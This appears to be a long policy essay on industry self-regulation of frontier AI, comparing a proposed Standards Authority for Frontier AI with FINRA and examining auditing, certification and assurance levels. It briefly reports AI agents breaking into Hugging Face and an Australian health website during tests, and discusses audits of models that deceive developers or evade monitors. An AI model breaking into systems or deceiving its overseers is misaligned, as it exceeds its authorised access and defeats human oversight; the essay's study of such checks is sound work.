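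Accounts of the failure differ in emphasis. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), an article on a Chinese financial news site, blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Zuckerberg reportedly also called Trump about the regulator, though both models under consideration were industry-run (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*).

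The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more, 李 reported. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

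In early December 2026, SAFA still seemed to be only a plan. The most solid reports were still those from late September, and no large news organisation appeared to have confirmed a launch.

According to 李's account of the September report, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify auditors and specify how developers should carry out their existing safety commitments. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.

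The group's list of possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former Secretary of State, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Its possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group hadn't yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano's two roles illustrate how hard it is to find people who understand frontier models and have no tie to a developer.

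### What FINRA has and the AI plans lack

Under federal securities law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and join FINRA. Members pay fees based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading volume. FINRA writes rules, inspects members' records, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The SEC must approve most new FINRA rules. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

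If a broker trades far too often in a client's account to earn commissions and FINRA fines the firm, the firm can't resign and carry on as before, because it's illegal to deal with the public without being a member. By contrast, a developer that disliked a finding by SAFA could apparently leave.

| | FINRA | Proposal of July 14 | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokerage firms | Voluntary, with a compulsory test later | Undecided |
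| Money | Mainly members' fees | Mostly from industry | No details |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives, in unstated proportions | No details |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Later, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not set out |
| Government oversight | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Federal, by an unnamed agency | None |

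SAFA therefore lacks the two features that make FINRA a regulator: compulsory membership and oversight by a government agency. These depend on each other. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation may not exercise that kind of government power unsupervised. SAFA could avoid this problem by having no legal powers, but it would then have to rely on contracts with its members and their wish to avoid embarrassment.

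An executive order probably couldn't have filled the gap. The SEC has explicit statutory authority over self-regulatory organisations, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association in much the same way, although Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with such authority. Both agencies act under laws about financial markets. Neither law requires AI developers to join a self-regulatory organisation, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

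FINRA's critics doubt that even the full set of powers is enough. Kahn quotes a former enforcement chief who said that some large firms find an occasional fine cheaper than proper compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but didn't use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG has an interest in finding fault because it advises law firms that bring securities cases, but others can check the public records of complaints and disciplinary cases it used.

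An AI standards body would be hard to check in the same way. Bad brokers leave angry clients, whereas a body that was too lenient about biological weapons might look successful for years. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can lose one without much harm to its budget.

### Money, access and the board

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded evaluator to a credit-rating agency. A bank that sells bonds pays the agency to rate them and can take its business elsewhere if it dislikes the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. A single AI body would at least prevent developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but they could still threaten to stop funding it.

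Suppose three developers each contribute $30 million to an annual budget of $100 million. Any one of them could threaten to withdraw 30 percent of the budget over a rule it disliked. If each instead signed five contracts of $6 million a year, with one expiring each year, it could withhold only 6 percent of the budget in the first year. A fee imposed by law would remove the threat.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend multi-year funding agreements that also guarantee access to models, including unreleased models that a company uses internally. A review shortly before release can't prevent harm during development. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. A developer that controls access can also withhold its most worrying model even if it pays its dues on time.

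They would go further and split the work. Industry could pay for shared testing software, perhaps through MLCommons, while organisations with a record of public-interest work, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would run the evaluations. Whoever defined "safe" and "tested" would take no industry money. Defining these terms is the right function to protect from industry influence, since a change in a definition can help a company more than a favourable test result can. But independent funding is scarce. Governments can supply it, with the drawbacks of public funding, while several of the largest private donors to AI safety have also invested in AI companies.

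Giving public members a majority on the board doesn't guarantee its independence. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. If eight of a board's 15 members are public members, the independent majority disappears as soon as one of them hopes for a job at a frontier developer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest conflict-of-interest rules and a stable career path for evaluators, so that evaluation doesn't become a step towards a better-paid job in industry.

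### Who sits on the committees now

Established standards bodies also rely heavily on industry. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. About 55 percent came from companies or consultancies, and about 9 percent from civil society. Small firms are hard to identify in this count because a one-person consultancy falls in the same category as Microsoft.

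If JTC 21's companies and consultancies counted as one interest category, they would be well over ANSI's one-third limit for safety standards. The European system's safeguard is instead that national delegations cast the votes. EU law also provides for groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses to take part, but they have no vote on the finished text.

Capture means that an industry has bent the rules in its own favour. A high share of industry members doesn't prove capture, because companies employ most of the people who know how the systems work, and these companies often disagree with one another. A headcount also doesn't reflect how much more time large companies can put into committee work. To detect capture, someone would have to compare successive drafts and record who proposed each change that weakened a requirement.

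SAFA would start from a much narrower base than JTC 21, because its three founders all sell the same kind of product. Its first committee could meet ANSI's limit only if the founders gave at least two-thirds of the seats to others.

### Technical questions and choices of value

Mueller and Yoo's *Taking Standards Seriously* defends private standards as a second-best option, while conceding that accountability slows standard-setting. Legislation has more democratic authority, but Congress was still considering several competing AI safety proposals in November 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A standard from a committee that has to hear objections is clearly better than no rules, or than rules that each company writes for itself.

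Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), object to leaving such choices to industry because they aren't purely technical. For example, a filter might have two settings. The strict one blocks 99.9 percent of requests for help with chemical weapons, but also 2 percent of ordinary chemistry questions. The lenient one blocks 99 percent of the weapons requests and 0.1 percent of the ordinary questions. If people ask a million ordinary chemistry questions a day, the strict setting blocks 20,000 of them and the lenient one 1,000. Engineers can measure these figures, but they can't determine by measurement whether the extra protection is worth refusing 19,000 more ordinary questions a day.

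Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better methods. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies behind SAFA, and has argued in print that too much reliance on self-regulation leaves AI companies unaccountable to the public.

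Their scheme could reproduce the credit-rating problem, because a company would look for the most lenient regulator. The government could withdraw a lenient regulator's licence, but only if it could recognise the leniency. That takes expertise the government lacks, which was the reason for using private regulators. A defender of committees can also accept most of the objection by having the committee develop the filter test and publish the figures for both settings, and a public authority choose between the settings. SAFA, as reported, has no public authority to make that choice.

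### Rivals and open models

Meta and other opponents of federal review have argued that it would hold American companies back while Chinese ones catch up. According to Tech Times, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks made this argument against the 90-day window in May. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). If each review took 30 days, a company that released a model every six weeks would have a model under review for about 70 percent of the year.

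The delay matters less than this figure suggests. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 19 percent in 30 days. The review can also overlap with the developer's own final tests, and the developer can keep working on its next model in the meantime. Under Hassabis's plan, a Chinese developer would face the same wait before it could sell to Americans. But the plan wouldn't delay its sales elsewhere, so the objection still partly holds.

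Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have more reason to worry. 李 reports fears that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers would struggle to take part in writing its standards. Neither these developers nor Meta were likely to be in the first round of evaluations, but SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. They might then have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Even fair rules would bring fixed costs that burden small developers more.

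The choice of test could decide whether developers of open or closed models survive. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, so testers learn little about what users can do with it by testing only the original version. If testers are allowed to retrain the model first, many capable open models will fail. A closed model with the same knowledge could pass, because its developer keeps the weights and runs a filter. The stricter test has a good safety reason behind it, since nobody can recall an open model after release. But SAFA's founders earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, so they shouldn't be the only ones who decide when the test is strict enough.

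Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who opposed the antitrust waiver, also accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic later signed an international declaration in favour of common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. His complaint is therefore harder to dismiss as opposition to standards in general. Hassabis would presumably point to the board seats for open-source representatives, but these help only if open-source developers choose the representatives themselves.

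### Self-regulation with and without a regulator

Other critics reject self-regulation for AI altogether. Stan reports that Bill Gates called it insufficient. After the voluntary White House Accord of September, Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that letting companies police themselves is "no substitute for hard law". The companies behind SAFA can answer that they first asked for federal oversight and didn't get it. A private body could start work within months, and a later law could take over its staff and tests.

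The record of older industries partly supports both sides. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people, American chemical companies set up a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. At the time the programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties, so a company could join to improve its reputation and change very little.

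The nuclear industry did better. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators of American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports its findings to their managers. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits the institute with large improvements in safety. But a government regulator that could close plants backed the institute, and the operators knew that another accident anywhere would threaten all of them.

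Frontier developers may have a similar shared interest, because a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for every company. But they compete much harder than electricity companies with local monopolies did, so each has more to gain from releasing models quickly. SAFA as reported is closer to early Responsible Care, although its plan to certify outside auditors is a point in its favour. It could add penalties by contract, such as a deposit that a member loses if it breaks a rule. Its founders could also commit in its charter to accept a government supervisor as soon as a law provides one.

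### Membership across borders

An American body, public or private, will struggle to set rules for other countries. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards, and want to reserve seats for those governments. Kahn is a little more hopeful, because many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines and might rely on a strict AI body in the same way. But he points out that this wouldn't stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own military.

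In Fort's three models for international work, governments hold the seats through their AI institutes. In one model, the members are the signatories of the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which are the European Union and ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia. A second model includes China, the United States and perhaps other signatories, and the third is open to all countries.

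Fort found the first group the most responsive and the third the most legitimate, but the groups also differ in expertise. The American and British institutes have tested frontier models for years, so the first group would start with much of the necessary knowledge. But in July 2026 a Chinese company, Moonshot, released a model that Kahn described as almost equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A group without China would know less about such models and could do little about them. A global group would include everyone with expertise, but most of its members would have few specialists to send. The second group therefore looks more attractive than it did when Fort wrote in 2024, if the American and Chinese governments can agree on anything specific.

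Canada, France, four other countries and ten companies have endorsed the Paris call for AI safety and security, the declaration that Cohere signed. BetaKit notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce it. Signing was therefore easy for most signatories, and the commitments don't yet bind the two countries that matter most or two of the most important companies.

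### Rules set by the state

On November 10, 2026, Australia announced a plan that puts a government in charge from the start. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), any frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country would have to manage serious risks, publish a safety framework, report incidents quickly, keep its models secure and allow independent evaluation of them. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

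The government had a recent reason not to rely on voluntary reporting. OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website, and the government considered the disclosure of the incident inadequate. A review made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider mandatory reporting of such incidents within set deadlines.

Unlike SAFA, the Australian plan has compulsory rules and penalties, and voters can remove the government behind it. But it does not yet have a draft law, a starting date or a threshold for deciding which companies it covers. Australia also has much less leverage than the United States, because a developer could withdraw its newest model from the country and lose little. The regulator might then have to choose between weakening a requirement and leaving Australians without the model.

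Anthropic has proposed a federally run system for the United States while it helps to plan SAFA. According to Baker Botts, its draft bill would require outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce to review each large developer regularly. Evaluators would have to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill to the department within 72 hours. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or the model's escape from its developer's control. That is a high bar, and the bill would override some stricter state laws, but it would give the government a power over releases that SAFA would not have.

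A state-run regime still needs detailed tests, and a country with no frontier developer will be tempted to use tests written elsewhere. If SAFA publishes the first usable set, Australia's regulator may well adopt it, and three American companies will then have written much of Australia's AI law. The regulator can limit their influence by asking its own institute to review each test and by keeping the power to set a stricter threshold than SAFA's.

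## Checking compliance and stating what a pass means

A regulator that sets a strict threshold still needs someone to check whether companies meet it. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a chatbot from a company that claims to follow ISO/IEC 42001. The hospital can't inspect the company, so it relies on a certificate from an assessor. It can't judge the assessor either, so it relies on an accreditor, which checks that assessors are competent and impartial. The ANSI National Accreditation Board does this in the United States, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service in Britain. Accreditors also examine one another's work, so a hospital in London can accept a certificate from an assessor in Chicago.

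### From self-declaration to certification

The cheapest form of conformity assessment is self-declaration, in which a company checks its own product and signs a statement that it complies. The EU's AI Act accepts this for most high-risk uses, including recruitment. Self-declaration works best when an inspector can easily expose a false statement, for example by buying a toy and measuring its parts, and less well when the evidence is on the company's own computers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's new laws on AI auditors, said industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

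A large customer, such as a bank, can insist on auditing its supplier. A company can also pay an outside laboratory to test one version of its system. Certification goes further because the assessor checks again later and can withdraw the certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Under the general rules, auditors first read the company's documents and then visit to see whether staff follow them. They return at least once a year, and the certificate expires after three years unless a fuller audit renews it. A certification body may not certify a management system that it recently helped to set up. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI, including what auditors must know about the technology and how much time an audit needs.

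These rules should keep out auditors who know nothing about AI, but they don't supply the risk limits that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. Annual visits are also infrequent for a frontier developer. One that releases a model every six weeks will release eight or nine between visits.

### Access to the model, access to people

To check the rule that a model must refuse 99 percent of nerve-agent requests, an assessor can send the requests through an ordinary customer account. A more thorough test requires access to versions without filters, so that the assessor can tell whether the model itself refuses or a filter blocks its answer. The assessor also has to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use.

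To check that a named executive reviewed the test results before release, the assessor needs both records and accounts from staff. The minutes may show that the executive approved the release, while an engineer remembers that the results arrived the next morning. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the related point to NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

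Access is of little use if assessors don't have time to examine what they are given. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

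An assessor can also judge one system correctly but misjudge the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. The public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use a riskier model internally. A developer may relax a filter the week after the audit. Models that are safe in separate conversations may do harm when software links them into an agent. Or the public service may be secure while the servers that hold the weights are exposed.

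Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that a finding lapses when its assumptions no longer hold. A pass on the nerve-agent test, for example, might lapse as soon as the developer replaced its filter. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor everyday changes automatically.

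Developers worry that deeper access will leak their secrets. To reduce that risk, auditors can work on company premises or on monitored devices, as advisers do before a merger. The test environment also has to hide held-out questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried technology that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

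### California's auditors

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors. Under AB 1405, only auditors registered with the state may conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029. Such an audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, applicants for registration must submit their operating procedure, citing applicable standards such as those of ISO and NIST. Each audit report must describe its limitations. Neither law requires any AI company to have an audit.

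A state law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 will therefore judge a developer in large part against the developer's own framework. The auditor's procedure may refer to an ISO standard without requiring the developer to meet that standard.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher rank for auditors, called independent verification organisations. The state will designate those that show expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying metrics and methods for assessing them, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These organisations will therefore use their own metrics and methods, although the state will also convene working groups to identify standards.

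According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have had a seven-member state commission write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a stricter one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The commission would have published the standards and reviewed them at least once a year. The legislature dropped the commission, which was the part of the bill that most resembled a standards body.

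The legislature also weakened the effect of a pass in court. An early draft presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This seems wise while auditors choose their own methods, because strong legal protection would reward developers for finding the least demanding auditor.

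Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to implement them faster. It must publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and open the register of auditors that year. He also asked for advice on placing these organisations inside frontier developers' offices and having them verify the developers' safety frameworks.

### The White House Accord

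Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on September 29. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team tests whether the controls work, an outside auditor tests them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The Accord doesn't specify what the auditor must test, who qualifies as an auditor or whether anyone publishes the findings.

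CNA (2026) reported that the companies accepted dates for some of this on December 3. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The companies also set these standards themselves, so two auditors could pass two developers that had promised quite different things. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and a common text from those meetings would make the audits easier to compare. The government has its own rules for frontier models, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that it wasn't publishing them.

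### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on November 16, partly to meet its commitments under the Accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

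The terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Unlike a general promise that a model is safe, these claims are specific enough for an assessor to disprove.

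Apollo will publish two reports, under conditions quoted in the blogger thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

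In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements give them less. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to, and Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. METR's work will be narrower than an assessment it proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, concludes that the assessments aren't truly independent. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards exist yet for assessors who work inside a company.

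| Check | Yardstick | Who chose the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A published standard with no risk limit | An international committee |
| Covered audit under AB 1405 | State law, with references to standards | The legislature, and partly the developer through its framework |
| Assessment under SB 813 | Metrics and methods | The verification organisation |
| White House Accord | Minimum internal standards | The developer |
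| OpenAI's November agreements | Specific questions or claims | OpenAI and the assessor |

Assessors who choose their own methods can find dangers that no committee has thought of. OpenAI's account of its earlier testing programme describes open-ended work of this kind, in which outside teams "apply their own methods". But the Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors often design their research differently, so clean reports from two assessors can't easily be compared. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) offers lessons that the company hopes will inform standards. A standards body could require a minimum set of tests for every developer and leave the assessor time to look for other problems.

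### Levels of safety and levels of scrutiny

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a standards body to state how much a standard reduces the worst risks when properly applied. IEC 61508 comes closest to doing this. It covers electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates.

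| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems used rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

An engineer works out how reliable a shutdown system must be from the accident rate the company will accept. Suppose the pressure gets too high once in ten years, and the company wants an explosion no more than once in 50,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies, so it needs SIL 3.

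These calculations rely on long records of how quickly hardware parts wear out. Software fails whenever the conditions for a particular fault occur, and nobody knows in advance how often that will be. IEC 61508 therefore recommends stricter design and testing methods at each higher level, rather than setting a measured failure rate for the software, and assumes that these methods make the software good enough. Even this standard switches from results to process where results are hard to measure. Its 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

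The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven levels. A higher level means that evaluators checked the claims about a product more thoroughly, and the vendor usually has a large say in what those claims are. At the lowest level, evaluators mainly test whether the product works as described. At the highest, the developer must also supply mathematical proofs about its design. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002, and the following August the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in it. The certificate did not guarantee that the product had no such flaws, but a customer could easily have read the "4" as a safety rating.

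Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors might conclude | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with outside access to a system and a few internal documents | They found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyber-attack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
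| AAL-2 | Months, with some access to internal workings, records and staff | The company's tests give the reported results, and it followed its release rule | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | The company had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Permanent, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by several teams | The company keeps an agreed limit even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

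Like the Common Criteria, the AALs grade scrutiny, so an auditor could reach a highly reliable conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor. But at the higher levels, the audit covers the whole company and allows for the possibility that it is lying, which makes the result a better estimate of the actual danger. The AALs therefore fall between the other two scales, though much closer to the Common Criteria, because no AAL specifies a failure rate.

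In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI seems to fall between the two levels. Its length and access to training records resemble AAL-2, but it covers four claims, and OpenAI controls which staff take part.

### Attaching a number to an AI standard

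A standard for frontier models might claim that compliance reduces the risk of an AI-assisted chemical attack by a factor of 100. The 99 percent rule on nerve-agent requests, which lets one request in a hundred through, could support that figure only if an attacker asks once. If attempts are independent, five requests reduce the factor to about 20, and a hundred reduce it to 1.6. The same test result is consistent with any of these factors, depending on how soon the developer notices and blocks the account.

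Adding a second safeguard raises a similar problem. Suppose the model wrongly answers one request in 100, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 50. If the failures are independent, one request in 5,000 gets through. But the disguises that fool the model may also fool the filter. If the filter misses half of the answers that the model wrongly gives, one request in 200 gets through. A standard that claimed one in 5,000 would then be wrong by a factor of 25, even if the original measurements of each safeguard were correct.

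A claim about absolute risk requires still more information. The expected number of additional attacks each year is N × f × h, where N is the number of people who seriously try, f is the chance that such a person gets past the safeguards, and h is how much the model's help raises that person's chance of carrying out an attack. Tests can give some idea of f. But if N could be anything from 5 to 500, and h anything from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the estimate varies by a factor of 10,000 even if f is known exactly.

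Someone also has to compare the estimates with what happens. To show by testing alone that a system in constant use has at most 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, engineers would need about 300 million hours without one, or about 34,000 years on a single machine. A chatbot with a million conversations running at any moment would reach that total in less than two weeks. But the developer has no reliable count of failures, because a person who obtains weapon instructions doesn't report the failure, and the developer may replace the model before anyone discovers it.

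This is probably why AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 don't yet carry credible figures for risk reduction.

Insurers have a commercial reason to find such figures. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI changes too quickly for models based on past claims. They propose using test scores in place of some of the missing data when setting prices, and treating an audit against a recognised standard as a sign of lower risk. If companies that passed a standard then made fewer claims, insurers could estimate what a pass was worth. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so this is partly a plan for its own market, but insurers lose money when their estimates are wrong.

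Standards bodies could use insurance claims to calibrate a standard against common losses, such as those caused by a chatbot that promises refunds its owner doesn't offer, but catastrophes are too rare to produce enough claims. Trout and colleagues expect the largest risks to need special institutions, such as a mutual insurer owned by the developers, or government support.

For now, a standards body can make narrower claims that are true. After the nerve-agent test, a certificate could state that a named team made 300 independent attempts over two weeks with specified tools and obtained no usable instructions. By the 3/n bound, this rules out a failure rate above about 1 percent for attempts of that kind. The certificate should also give an expiry date, list the changes that would invalidate it sooner, and state that nobody has estimated the risk of an attack. Companies may find such a certificate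 less useful in advertising than a grade of "Excellent", but a hospital or regulator would know what it was relying on.

### When the assessed company pays

In most certification schemes, the company chooses and pays its assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies have. The conflict can be worse when the assessor also sells the company other services. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that greatly overstated Enron's profits, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

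An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on how to reduce the problem. Industrial plants there hired private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly selected group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

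The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants received them together. A second team could also check a chimney reading definitively by measuring again, while a judgement about a company's safety culture is much harder to check. Still, an AI standards body could copy most of the design. Developers would pay into a common fund, the body would assign assessors, and another team would repeat a sample of the tests.

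The remedies in force are milder. Under AB 1405, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who had major responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. These rules would have prohibited some of Andersen's conflicts, but they seem to leave companies free to choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their finances and work under standard terms, and want someone other than the audited company to be required to pay for audits at AAL-3. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, which assess AI developers and would gain work from the proposal as well as face its restrictions.

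Assessors also need the freedom to publish. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the law require developers to give an independent evaluator the unredacted version of their latest risk report. The evaluator would publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's risk estimate. It would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise generally be free to publish its concerns, even about how the developer behaved during the review. Under those terms, Apollo could probably report what employees told it even if OpenAI had not formally confirmed it.

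Someone also has to set rules for the auditors and check their work. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods. They argue that fixed audit standards are "actively harmful" because such standards multiply, contradict one another and soon go out of date. ChatGPT, for example, gained a new underlying model, image recognition and image generation in less than a year. An unchanged model that only writes code may also become more dangerous when someone else releases better software for designing biological agents. "Harmful" seems too strong for a standard with a clear scope and an expiry date, but it does describe a certificate that customers still trust after the system has changed.

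The board would have auditors examine the whole development process and the company's safety culture, as inspectors do in the nuclear industry. Brundage and colleagues favour a similar "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. Its inspectors found that in about 40 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2022, the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the overall rate is probably lower. Still, two decades of supervision had exposed faults in audits without making audits reliable.

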